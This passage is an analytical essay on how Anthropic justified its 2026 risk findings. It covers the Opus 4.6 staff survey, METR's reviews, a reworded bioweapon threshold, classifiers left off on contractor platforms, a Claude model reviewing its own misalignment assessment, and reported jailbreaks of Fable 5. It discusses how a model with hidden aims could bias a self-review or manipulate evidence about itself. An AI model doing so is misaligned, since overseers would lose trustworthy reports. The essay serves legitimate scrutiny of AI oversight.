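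When Anthropic looked at how its staff used Opus 4.6, it found a significant number of research tasks that the model had failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. This may be the best evidence in the system card, because a model that often fails the easy parts of a job has not fully automated it. Anthropic gave this evidence one short paragraph, with no count of the tasks and no examples.

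### Sixteen answers

Anthropic said that its determination rested primarily on the survey. Its argument ran as follows:

1. The automated tests can no longer rule the threshold out.
2. People who do AI research and engineering at Anthropic can judge whether the model could do a junior colleague's job.
3. Anthropic asked 16 of them whether, within three months, better scaffolding and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.
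4. Eleven answered that this was unlikely, three that it was likely, and two that it was already possible.
5. Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". It reported that they had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection.
6. So none of the 16 believed that the model met the threshold, and Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed.

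The second step is reasonable, since these people know the job from doing it. In their comments, they said that the model had plenty of "raw power" and sometimes finished a junior researcher's week of work in under a day with some help. But they said it lacked taste, lost track of context in large codebases, and had trouble revising a plan given new information.

Anthropic also had a reason to contact the five, because several had given inconsistent answers, for example that the model could replace a junior researcher but probably could not handle a week-long task even with human assistance. But it contacted only people whose answers pointed toward a crossing, so the follow-up could lower the number of high answers but not raise it. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, by imagining a harder threshold than the real one.

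Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many high answers would count as a crossing. It wrote that it would broadly expect a model over the threshold to get many high answers, from staff in most or all areas of its work. Anthropic could have argued that five out of 16 (31%) fell short of this expectation, without changing anybody's answer. That argument would have looked weaker than a unanimous result but been harder to fault.

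Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, thought Anthropic was right to release the model with ASL-3 protections, but he was dismayed that it had based the decision on a staff survey. He thought its system for making these decisions had broken down, though he added that every other company's system was worse.

### What a unanimous result can show

The lowest answer available in the survey was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. Even if all 16 respondents had chosen it from the start, their answers would not have shown whether they put the chance at 45% or at 1%.

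The small size of the group also limits the result. Even if Anthropic had picked 16 staff at random and none had dissented, the share of dissenters among all its technical staff could be as high as about 17%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. (If 17% of staff dissented, a random group of 16 would contain no dissenters about one time in 20, because 0.83^16 is about 0.05.) The same kind of calculation on the first answers, with five dissenters, gives a range from 11% to 59%.

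These figures apply only to a random sample, but Anthropic chose its respondents deliberately. Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of its models. This time Anthropic included staff from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It also acknowledged that people with little experience of a model are poorly placed to judge it. The published information doesn't show which of these effects was larger, so the true uncertainty is wider than 17% suggests, and the error could be in either direction.

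The change of sample also makes the survey hard to compare with earlier ones. Respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. Anthropic noted that these estimates were more modest than those in its earlier surveys. Since those surveys had focused on heavy users, the lower figure does not show that the model helps people less.

The share of staff who dissent is also different from the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. If 17% of staff thought the model could replace a junior colleague in their own area, it might still be useless in other areas, and Anthropic's threshold concerns the whole job. The calculation shows only that a unanimous group of 16 can rule out little.

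### From a gray zone to "very low"

In the system card, Anthropic described its case for ruling out the threshold as "more tenuous than for any previous model". It said that it could not tell how far the model was from the threshold, and that near-future models would very probably be able to cross it.

Later in February, Anthropic sounded more confident in its *Risk Report* (2026). It wrote in the summary that Opus 4.6 was "far from" fully automating research in key domains, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". On the survey it wrote: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." It did not mention the five initial answers there, but referred readers to the system card, which included them.

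The tone changed partly because Anthropic was answering a different question in each document. In the system card, it asked whether the model could replace one junior researcher, while in the Risk Report it asked whether the model could automate nearly all research work in fields such as AI, energy and cyberwarfare. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 might be approaching parity with entry-level staff on well-defined tasks, but a model can be close to replacing a junior researcher and still be far from replacing an entire laboratory.

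A model that cannot replace a junior researcher presumably cannot replace a laboratory either, so the survey bears on the larger question. But calling the risk "low" requires more than finding that the model has probably not crossed the threshold. A respondent who saw a 1% chance that Opus 4.6 can automate research would have chosen the same answer as one who saw a 40% chance. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 100 models with this ability would lead to a catastrophe. The risk would then be one in 10,000 for the first respondent and one in 250 for the second, and few people would call one in 250 very low for a catastrophe.

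The finding also shortened the Risk Report. Anthropic considered the model's limited abilities enough to keep the risk low, so it did not separately discuss how people use the model or how the model behaves in this area. It said it would have to write a more comprehensive report if it became less confident about those limits.

### METR's method and its objections

METR published its review on May 8, 2026. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers picked out five claims and assessed them on three measures:

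- adequacy of information: whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly, or left ambiguities that it could easily have cleared up;
- analytical rigor: whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether Anthropic was realistic about how strong it was;
- agreement: whether METR thought there was strong support for the claim, from the Risk Report or from anywhere else.

METR rated agreement separately from the other measures, so a reviewer could call a claim true but badly supported. METR also graded each objection by its severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the main conclusion, and a critical issue is likely to affect the main conclusion. METR had nine objections to the Risk Report as Anthropic first published it, and graded none of them critical.

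| Objection | Measure | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest survey answer covered every chance below 50% | Rigor | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge how AI affects their work | Rigor | Significant |
| AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it | Rigor | Significant |
| Anthropic did not argue that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Rigor | Significant |
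| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Information | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with people who gave high answers | Rigor | Minor |
| The survey's wording could encourage low answers | Rigor | Minor |
| Only 16 people responded | Rigor | Minor |
| Anthropic left out the word "modest" when it described the question | Rigor | Minor |

Several of these objections depend on details that only METR had seen. Anthropic had titled the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and stated at the top that it was a main input to the decision on ASL-4. METR did not think stating the purpose was wrong, but thought the title and the statement would plausibly make staff somewhat more likely to rule ASL-4 out. The label on the table containing the main question seems worse, because it referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so respondents could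 see what answer Anthropic expected.

METR's criticism of the follow-up messages was fairly mild. Employees may feel more pressure in a conversation with a colleague than when filling in a form, but METR had read summaries of the exchanges and saw no reason to think that anyone had pressed the five employees hard.

Those exchanges showed that one of the five never said directly that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and wrongly counted the person among those who thought the threshold unmet. Anthropic could accurately have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some of them after a follow-up, and that one had not directly answered. The correction makes little numerical difference, since the upper limit for a random group of 15 is about 18% instead of 17%. But Anthropic stated "none of the participants"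 as fact without having an answer from one of them.

The survey result also looked stronger because Anthropic left out the word "modest" when describing it in the Risk Report. Respondents had considered what the model could do with modest improvements to its scaffolding. Without that word, readers might think that staff had ruled out a replacement even with much better tools. Anthropic had reported in the system card that an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's best result on one task.

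METR based its doubts about calibration on its own experiments. In its 2025 trial, experienced open-source programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 19% slower. If Anthropic's staff also tended to overrate AI, their low answers would be somewhat reassuring. However, METR most doubted people's ability to judge how good a model they had barely used could become with the best possible setup. The programmers in the trial had not faced that question, and people answering it could underrate the AI instead.

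The objection about acceleration does not depend on the survey. METR described a laboratory in which AI systems write all the code, run the experiments and analyze the results, while people choose what to investigate. Research there would not be fully automated, but it could progress much faster. For example, if coding, experiments and analysis take up 90% of a project's time and AI reduces that to almost nothing, the project takes about a tenth as long, with people still doing the rest.

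Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry support METR on this point, because they cover models that can fully automate "or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. In the Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that its models met neither description, although most of its evidence concerned automation. It did estimate how much extra computing power an older model would need to match a newer one, and thought progress had been fairly steady over the past year. It had low confidence in that estimate.

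METR thought Anthropic was probably right that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, but wanted an explicit argument. Anthropic had said only that AI research was the field it understood best. METR did not examine the question closely because it lacked expertise in weapons and cybersecurity.

### Right conclusion, inadequate evidence

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but probably would have disagreed if it had seen only the original Risk Report. It agreed because of its own tests of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete, and because the model had been on public sale for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of science.

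The lack of reports is good evidence about the public, because many people use the model and anyone who had fully automated a field of research would have strong reason to say so. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, which have the most computing power, can build the best scaffolds, and often keep their methods secret. However, Anthropic had privately shown METR an analysis of internal use, results on a capability index, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this material useful but still needed the outside evidence before it would call the risk very low.

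METR thought that Anthropic's argument could not support its conclusion, but the grades METR gave understate how serious this criticism was. By definition, an issue is critical only if it makes METR doubt the main conclusion. METR had accepted the conclusion on other grounds, so it could hardly grade any flaw in the argument as critical. It acknowledged that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if the answers had not reassured it.

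METR had reasoned similarly in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). It found the evidence generally clear and agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because the public had been using Opus 4.6 without major incidents.

Under *Chenery*, an agency could not have defended its decision with METR's outside evidence, most of which did not exist in early February.

This is arguably too strict for a company's voluntary finding. The public mainly wants to know whether the model is dangerous, and should use all the evidence available, as METR did. Anthropic had more evidence than it published, so its decision may have been better supported than its report shows. A wrong finding would also have done limited damage, because Anthropic had already written the sabotage report and applied the security required for a model that crosses the threshold. If critics treat a correct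 and unusually candid determination as a failure, other companies may conclude that it is safer to disclose less. OpenAI published nothing as revealing as the figures 11, 3 and 2 when it placed o3 below its biology threshold.

The opposing argument is that Anthropic needed a method that could detect a crossing in the next model, because it expected one soon. Its survey would have given the same unanimous result for a model with a 45% chance of meeting the threshold as for one with almost none. The outside evidence also arrived only because Anthropic had released the model. If the finding had been wrong, the same months of public use might have revealed the mistake through an accident. A company that relies on such evidence exposes other people to the risk that its determination is wrong. The unpublished material does not adequately support the finding on risk either, since METR had seen much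 of it and was still not convinced by it alone.

Anthropic was probably right that Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, and its published evidence moderately supported that conclusion. Anthropic also relied on this evidence for the stronger claim that the risk was "very low", which it failed to justify. Nobody should accept the same argument for a more capable model, though this does not mean that Anthropic should have withheld Opus 4.6.

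### The six questions applied to Opus 4.6

Anthropic stated its threshold plainly, though it did not say how many high survey answers would count as crossing it. It disclosed more unfavorable evidence than OpenAI had for o3, but the survey's exact wording and answer options became public only through METR. Its reasons connect the evidence to the finding, and a reader can identify the weak steps. It addressed the five respondents' contrary answers, but with a check that could only help its case.

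Anthropic also explained openly why it had moved from tests to a survey. It was less open about the change from an unclear margin in the system card to "far from" in the Risk Report. It should have told readers of the Risk Report that it was now measuring the distance to a higher bar. Anthropic gave its reasons for the threshold finding when it released the model, and nothing suggests that those reasons were insincere.

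### How METR carried out the review

The official review began on March 6, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR a confidential document. The document contained an internal review of the Risk Report, the survey questions, details of the follow-ups, and some results from monitoring for faster AI progress. METR also used material from its earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold the rest of this evidence from the public.

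METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on March 25 and a draft on April 14. It delivered the finished review on April 27 and published it 11 days later. By then Opus 4.6 had been on sale for three months, and the three-month period that the survey asked about had ended. Anthropic also had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and neither the Risk Report's argument nor the review applied to it. A review this slow comes too late to prevent a mistake in the determination it examines, though it can improve the company's next one.

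A nondisclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to redact sensitive information from the review, and allowed METR to say whether it had. Anthropic redacted nothing. Anthropic could also veto publication, which METR explained by saying that the two were still piloting the process. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic's decision to let a critical review be published counts in its favor, but doesn't show whether it would have allowed a harsher one. METR was allowed to say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would probably have noticed if it had never been published. Anthropic has since given a say in choosing reviewers to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to act independently of Anthropic's management.

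METR wrote two versions of its review. In the original, it assessed the Risk Report as it stood on April 27. In the updated version, it assumed that Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and restore the word "modest", so it dropped those two objections. In March, METR (2026) had likewise published one review of the Sabotage Risk Report and another of a revised text it expected Anthropic to release.

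This arrangement encourages a company to fix errors quickly, but it gives the company credit for fixes it hasn't yet made. In the updated version, METR reported no problem with how Anthropic had presented its evidence, when the public report still contained the miscount. METR reduced the risk of confusion by publishing both versions and recommending the original. It also promised another review if Anthropic's changes differed materially from what METR expected.

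It is unclear whether Anthropic made the correction. The entries in its public log of safety policy updates up to May 26, 2026, more than two weeks after METR published, do not mention the survey. The log mainly covers the policy, so Anthropic could have revised the Risk Report without adding an entry. A dated note beside the original sentence would have made any correction clear.

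## Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: a rewritten threshold and a corrected finding

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering February to July. It rated the risks from misaligned models, automated AI research and biological weapons as low. Anthropic had reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons in May, and it found that its models had not crossed the new version. It also corrected its February report, which had called one risk very low while a safeguard was off for about 50,000 people.

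### What the policy requires

Anthropic wrote the report under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes Anthropic's models as of a date at most 30 days before publication, which was July 15 for the August report. For each danger, Anthropic must give its evidence about what the models can do, describe its safeguards and how well they work, and assess the remaining risk. It must also discuss whether it has crossed the thresholds in its recommendations to the industry and whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and report noteworthy departures from the practices it described in the previous report. Anthropic promises to explain the reasoning behind its conclusions, so saying only that a threshold was not crossed, as OpenAI did for o3, would break the policy.

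Anthropic's experts draft the report and colleagues criticize it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report afterward, but they have to approve it only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from rivals' models.

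Anthropic may redact the public version for reasons that include legal requirements, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Since version 3.4 it must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason. The same version cut guaranteed access to the full text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic explained that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely. The change has a drawback, because Anthropic relies on these employees to object if the public version hides too much.

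External review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted.

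The first condition is circular because Anthropic's own finding that its models have not crossed the research threshold frees it from any duty to have outsiders check that finding. An agency, by contrast, cannot escape a court's review by deciding the question in its own favor. The condition also does not cover a model that may have crossed the threshold.

The Trust can fill this gap. Since April 2026 it has been able to request a review of all or part of any Risk Report, though the review may be private. It did not request one for the August report. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that, in the Trust's place, he would at least request one next time.

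### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

Anthropic has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for novel weapons. Until May 2026, a model crossed the higher one if it could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic changed this on May 26 in version 3.3, and a model now has to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing such weapons.

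Anthropic explains the new test with the example of a well-resourced team, which might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. Such a team would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design and deploy a novel weapon that could do damage comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse. If the team could both design and deploy the weapon with the model instead of the specialist, the model has crossed the threshold.

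Two weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the threshold. In August, Anthropic again reported that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant actors but do not meet the new test.

"Significantly uplift" and "significantly help" mean nearly the same thing. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had trouble concluding that Mythos 5 was below the threshold. It might have argued that the uplift was for lesser weapons than the threshold covered, or was too small to count, but the new wording made such an argument unnecessary.

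The only reason Anthropic gives for the revision in its log of policy changes is that it wanted the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". There is a good case for this. Almost any useful reference tool helps a weapons team to some degree, but a model that removed the need for a rare specialist would let many more teams attempt the work. The new wording also specifies the team, the task and the missing person, which makes it much easier to design a study around than "significantly help".

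Mowshowitz accepts that it is reasonable to worry most about a model replacing scarce experts, but objects to considering only that scenario. A team may lack a single piece of technical knowledge, and a model that supplied it could enable the team to succeed without replacing anyone. A model could also greatly speed up a team that already has its specialist. Neither model would cross the new threshold. By his account, Anthropic discounted the evidence of uplift from Mythos 5 partly because the model showed poor strategic judgment. That would not reassure him if the team's problem was tactical.

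Mowshowitz also expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, any leading developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it. He expects the same developers to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model even if it is technically below a threshold. Anthropic's conduct fits the second prediction too, since it put very strict biology filters on its new models despite finding them below the threshold. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he had written of version 3.0 that a policy the company can change at any time depends mainly on trust.

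If Anthropic had found the threshold crossed, it would have had to discuss whether it met its own security recommendation. For models past this threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not steal or misuse the models. It thinks this would probably require security close to the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organization. Anthropic's own security is still at ASL-3, which does not aim to stop attacks by governments.

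*FCC v. Fox* requires an agency to acknowledge a change of position and give good reasons for it. Anthropic meets the first condition because it published the new text, with a marked comparison to the old one, before relying on it. In February, by contrast, OpenAI announced that an existing rule contained a condition that critics could not find in it.

Anthropic does poorly on the second condition. A wish to "better track the threat model" could justify almost any amendment, whether it tightened or loosened the rule. A reader cannot tell from the phrase what was wrong with "significantly help", or whether any model was about to cross the old threshold. The August report covers the change in less than a page. Anthropic gave a better explanation when it revised its threshold for automated research in July. It described the case that had caused difficulty, said how the new text resolves it,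 and gave the reason.

The timing also needs an explanation, since Anthropic was probably already testing Mythos 5 when it changed the wording. That does not prove the test results prompted the change. Anthropic could have removed most of the suspicion that they did by reporting, for one release, whether the model crossed the threshold under the old wording and under the new one.

The finding does better on the other questions in the checklist. The new rule is clear, and Anthropic disclosed the uplift that counts against the finding and gave its reasons at the time. It also quantified the risk, so critics have specific estimates to dispute. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated a 1% to 10% chance that a given threat actor tries to make a novel weapon, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon or lets it escape.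 Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates he reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, are ten times as high, which would be consistent with about ten actors.

Mowshowitz thinks the figure for use is far too low. He also asks whether the chance of success should depend on how much the model helps. The new threshold is weak here because it doesn't count help from a model that cannot replace a specialist. If the estimates leave out that help, and it doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds, the upper estimate would rise from 1 in 50 to 1 in 25 and the model would still be below the threshold.

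### The contractors missing from the February report

The correction concerns known weapons, where Anthropic's case depends on the classifiers it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Because of an error, the classifiers did not run from then until April 2026 on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate their answers for training. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors' screening processes were too weak to stop even the less skilled attackers that the safeguards target. The same error kept the traffic out of Anthropic's review systems, so nobody noticed the problem for eleven months.

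Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately probed for dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the 378. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

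This is fairly reassuring, but reading flagged transcripts reveals only false alarms, not the dangerous conversations that Sonnet 5 missed. If 30 random transcripts contain no misuse, up to about one in ten transcripts in the whole group could still contain it, at 95% confidence.

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, but it still changed its February rating from "very low" to "low". The two judgments are consistent because a rating should reflect what the safeguards would have prevented, not whether the company was lucky. Anthropic also said that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely.

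In February, Anthropic "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Readers of the February report could not have found the mistake. Anthropic had presented its Risk Reports as looking beyond the models' own properties, but it tested how well the classifiers worked without establishing where they ran.

A route that classifiers don't cover can matter more than how good the classifiers are. Suppose classifiers stop 99% of dangerous requests wherever they run, but 5% of dangerous requests arrive by a route they don't cover. About 6% of all dangerous requests then get through, and perfect classifiers would lower this only to 5%.

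In the language of *State Farm*, Anthropic had ignored an important aspect of the problem. The omission was an oversight, but the information was in Anthropic's own systems. To catch it, a reviewer would have to ask for a list of every way people can reach the model and check that each safeguard operates on each one. Asking whether the developer disclosed its evidence would not have been enough.

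ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls the correction a "quiet retroactive downgrade". It was quiet in the sense that it appeared deep in a document of 186 pages, and most news coverage led with a different rating. But Anthropic identified the old finding, replaced it and explained why, which is more than it visibly did about the miscounted survey answer in the same February report. Anthropic said it disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps.

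Anthropic's corrected rating of this risk for February, when the gap was open, was low, the same as its August rating for July, after the gap was closed. The likelihood of other unknown gaps may explain why the rating didn't change, or the scale may be too coarse to show the difference. Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions.

The misalignment rating, which also rose from "very low" to "low", has a similar problem. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating, but that it had raised the rating because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Allowing for uncertainty in this way is sensible, but if the rating does not follow from the arguments, readers cannot tell from them what would raise or lower it again.

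### A review by the model under assessment

Anthropic also had a Claude model review the section on misalignment. It gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The task took 24 minutes. The review begins with the conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It describes the section as candid and largely faithful, then makes three criticisms, which The Next Web summarizes:

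- One part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which the section relied, had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had redacted in full an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published an abstracted version.

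Anthropic called the criticisms fair. It said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published the section anyway. The review also disclosed that senior people had argued both for and against raising the misalignment rating, and the public rarely learns of such divisions within a company.

The conflict is more serious than an employee's would be. Mythos 5 was one of the two main models the section assessed. If it had hidden aims, which Anthropic considered very unlikely, it would have had reason to call the section sound. A trustworthy model would also praise a sound section, so the praise is weak evidence.

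The criticisms are more useful because people can check them. Anthropic's staff could look up whether the data mechanism had failed, and Anthropic itself described such failures elsewhere in the report. A model can also search a huge internal record in minutes and compare it with a draft more thoroughly than an outside reviewer with a few weeks and a list of questions. The model works best as a source of leads for human reviewers to follow up.

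Anthropic requires external reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and to have incentives to be candid. This reviewer cannot replace them, because Anthropic trained it, chose the question and decided what to publish. Anthropic also warns that once AI can automate research, analysts must consider whether AI systems have manipulated the evidence about themselves.

### METR's reviews in October and November

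METR reviewed the same section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20. METR called the review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized the review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

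In its May review of the February report, METR had similarly agreed with Anthropic about the risk but doubted the argument for it. A reviewer who works only from the company's report can find weak reasoning in it, but is much less likely to find something the company has left out by mistake, such as the contractor platforms.

METR had far more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. The review drew on the private report and extensive internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. Anthropic had also found that those models had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but METR thought it plausible that they already had.

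A model can cross this threshold in two ways. The first is by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic's evidence on this had improved since the survey of 16 staff. The company now used CoBench, a test of how many past internal problems a model can trace to their cause. Anthropic's best internal model, known only as Model 2, scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its researchers would score about 85%. The February report gave no such figure to compare results against.

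The second way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. Anthropic defines this as a doubling of the previous rate that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and seems likely to lead to still faster progress. In its example, if a year normally multiplies a model's effective scale by 9, counting both more computing power and better algorithms, a doubled rate would multiply it by about 81. In July Anthropic specified that progress must speed up, so a case in which AI tools only kept it from slowing down would not count.

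Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR later estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of her colleagues' report, thought the threshold had already been crossed.

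These figures do not show that Anthropic's finding was wrong at the time. The lower part of METR's range is well short of a doubling, and METR was still receiving data in late October. But hindsight explains only part of the disagreement. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of the August report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

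METR could call the risk low and the threshold plausibly crossed without contradicting itself, because Anthropic treats the threshold as an early warning. The danger that concerns Anthropic is a much greater acceleration, in which effective scale grows at least a thousandfold in one year. A late warning is still a problem because it leaves less time to act. If Anthropic had concluded in August that the threshold was crossed, its policy would also have required external review of the report, as long as the redactions were significant. METR reviewed the report only because Anthropic chose to invite it.

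Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report within weeks on how fast the company is progressing and where it stands relative to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Judging a finding when the evidence is secret

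A developer can easily justify redacting the steps at which a model helped with a pathogen, the names of contractors, or instructions for getting around a safeguard. Readers can assess a finding without these details if the developer describes the kind of evidence and how strong it was.

Redactions of commercial secrets are harder to judge. Alongside its November review, METR published a wider study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap"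 for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

The safety argument is serious, but the same redaction protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose led Anthropic to redact a given passage. An independent reviewer who has seen the passage can at least say whether the safety reason is plausible. Anthropic asks reviewers to assess its redactions this way, but only in the formal reviews that its policy governs.

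On the public evidence, the fully redacted incident in the misalignment section is the least defensible redaction. The model's review included a less restrictive alternative, and Anthropic called the review's criticisms fair. A general account could have covered the kind of behavior that occurred, how Anthropic found out and how it changed the assessment. There may be a good reason why even that was impossible, but readers would need to know it.

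When a developer redacts evidence, a reader can first check whether the published reasons support the finding without it. If they do, the redaction matters little. If the finding depends on the redacted evidence, the reader should not count that evidence in the developer's favor until someone independent has seen it, but should not assume it is damaging either. The independent reviewer then needs to state publicly what kind of evidence it was, whether the conclusion depends on it, and whether it supports or weakens that conclusion.

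METR did much of this. It was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine it. Another competent reviewer might reach a different conclusion from the same ambiguous evidence, so readers who must rely on METR's judgment would learn more from a second independent review than from a longer summary by METR.

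## Claude Fable 5: a government restriction without published reasons

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without a license. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the department withdrew the order 18 days later. In effect, a government agency had decided that the models were too dangerous for most of the world to use. American agencies normally have to explain such decisions, but Commerce acted under a law that exempts it. It published no technical findings when it imposed or lifted the restriction.

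### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was good at hacking and had held it back from wide release. On June 9 it publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with added safeguards. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

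Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that Amazon and other companies then warned officials that users could get around the safeguards. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports of a method that unlocked the model's full cybersecurity abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working attacks. But Anthropic said the method had found only "minor" flaws, which other public models could also find.

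Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter on a Friday, three days after the release. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could not screen users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models worldwide. That weekend, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

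Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. According to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*, he wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for this access and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards and releases. He did not mention Fable 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models.

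Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes a post on X in which Lutnick cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models. The word "now" implies that something had changed. According to Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), Fable 5 came back with new guardrails that limited its abilities and passed requests to weaker models more often. Either these guardrails or Anthropic's promises could have led the government to lift the restriction, and Lutnick did not say which. Unlike new guardrails, a promise about future releases would not reduce the risk from Fable 5.

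### What the government said

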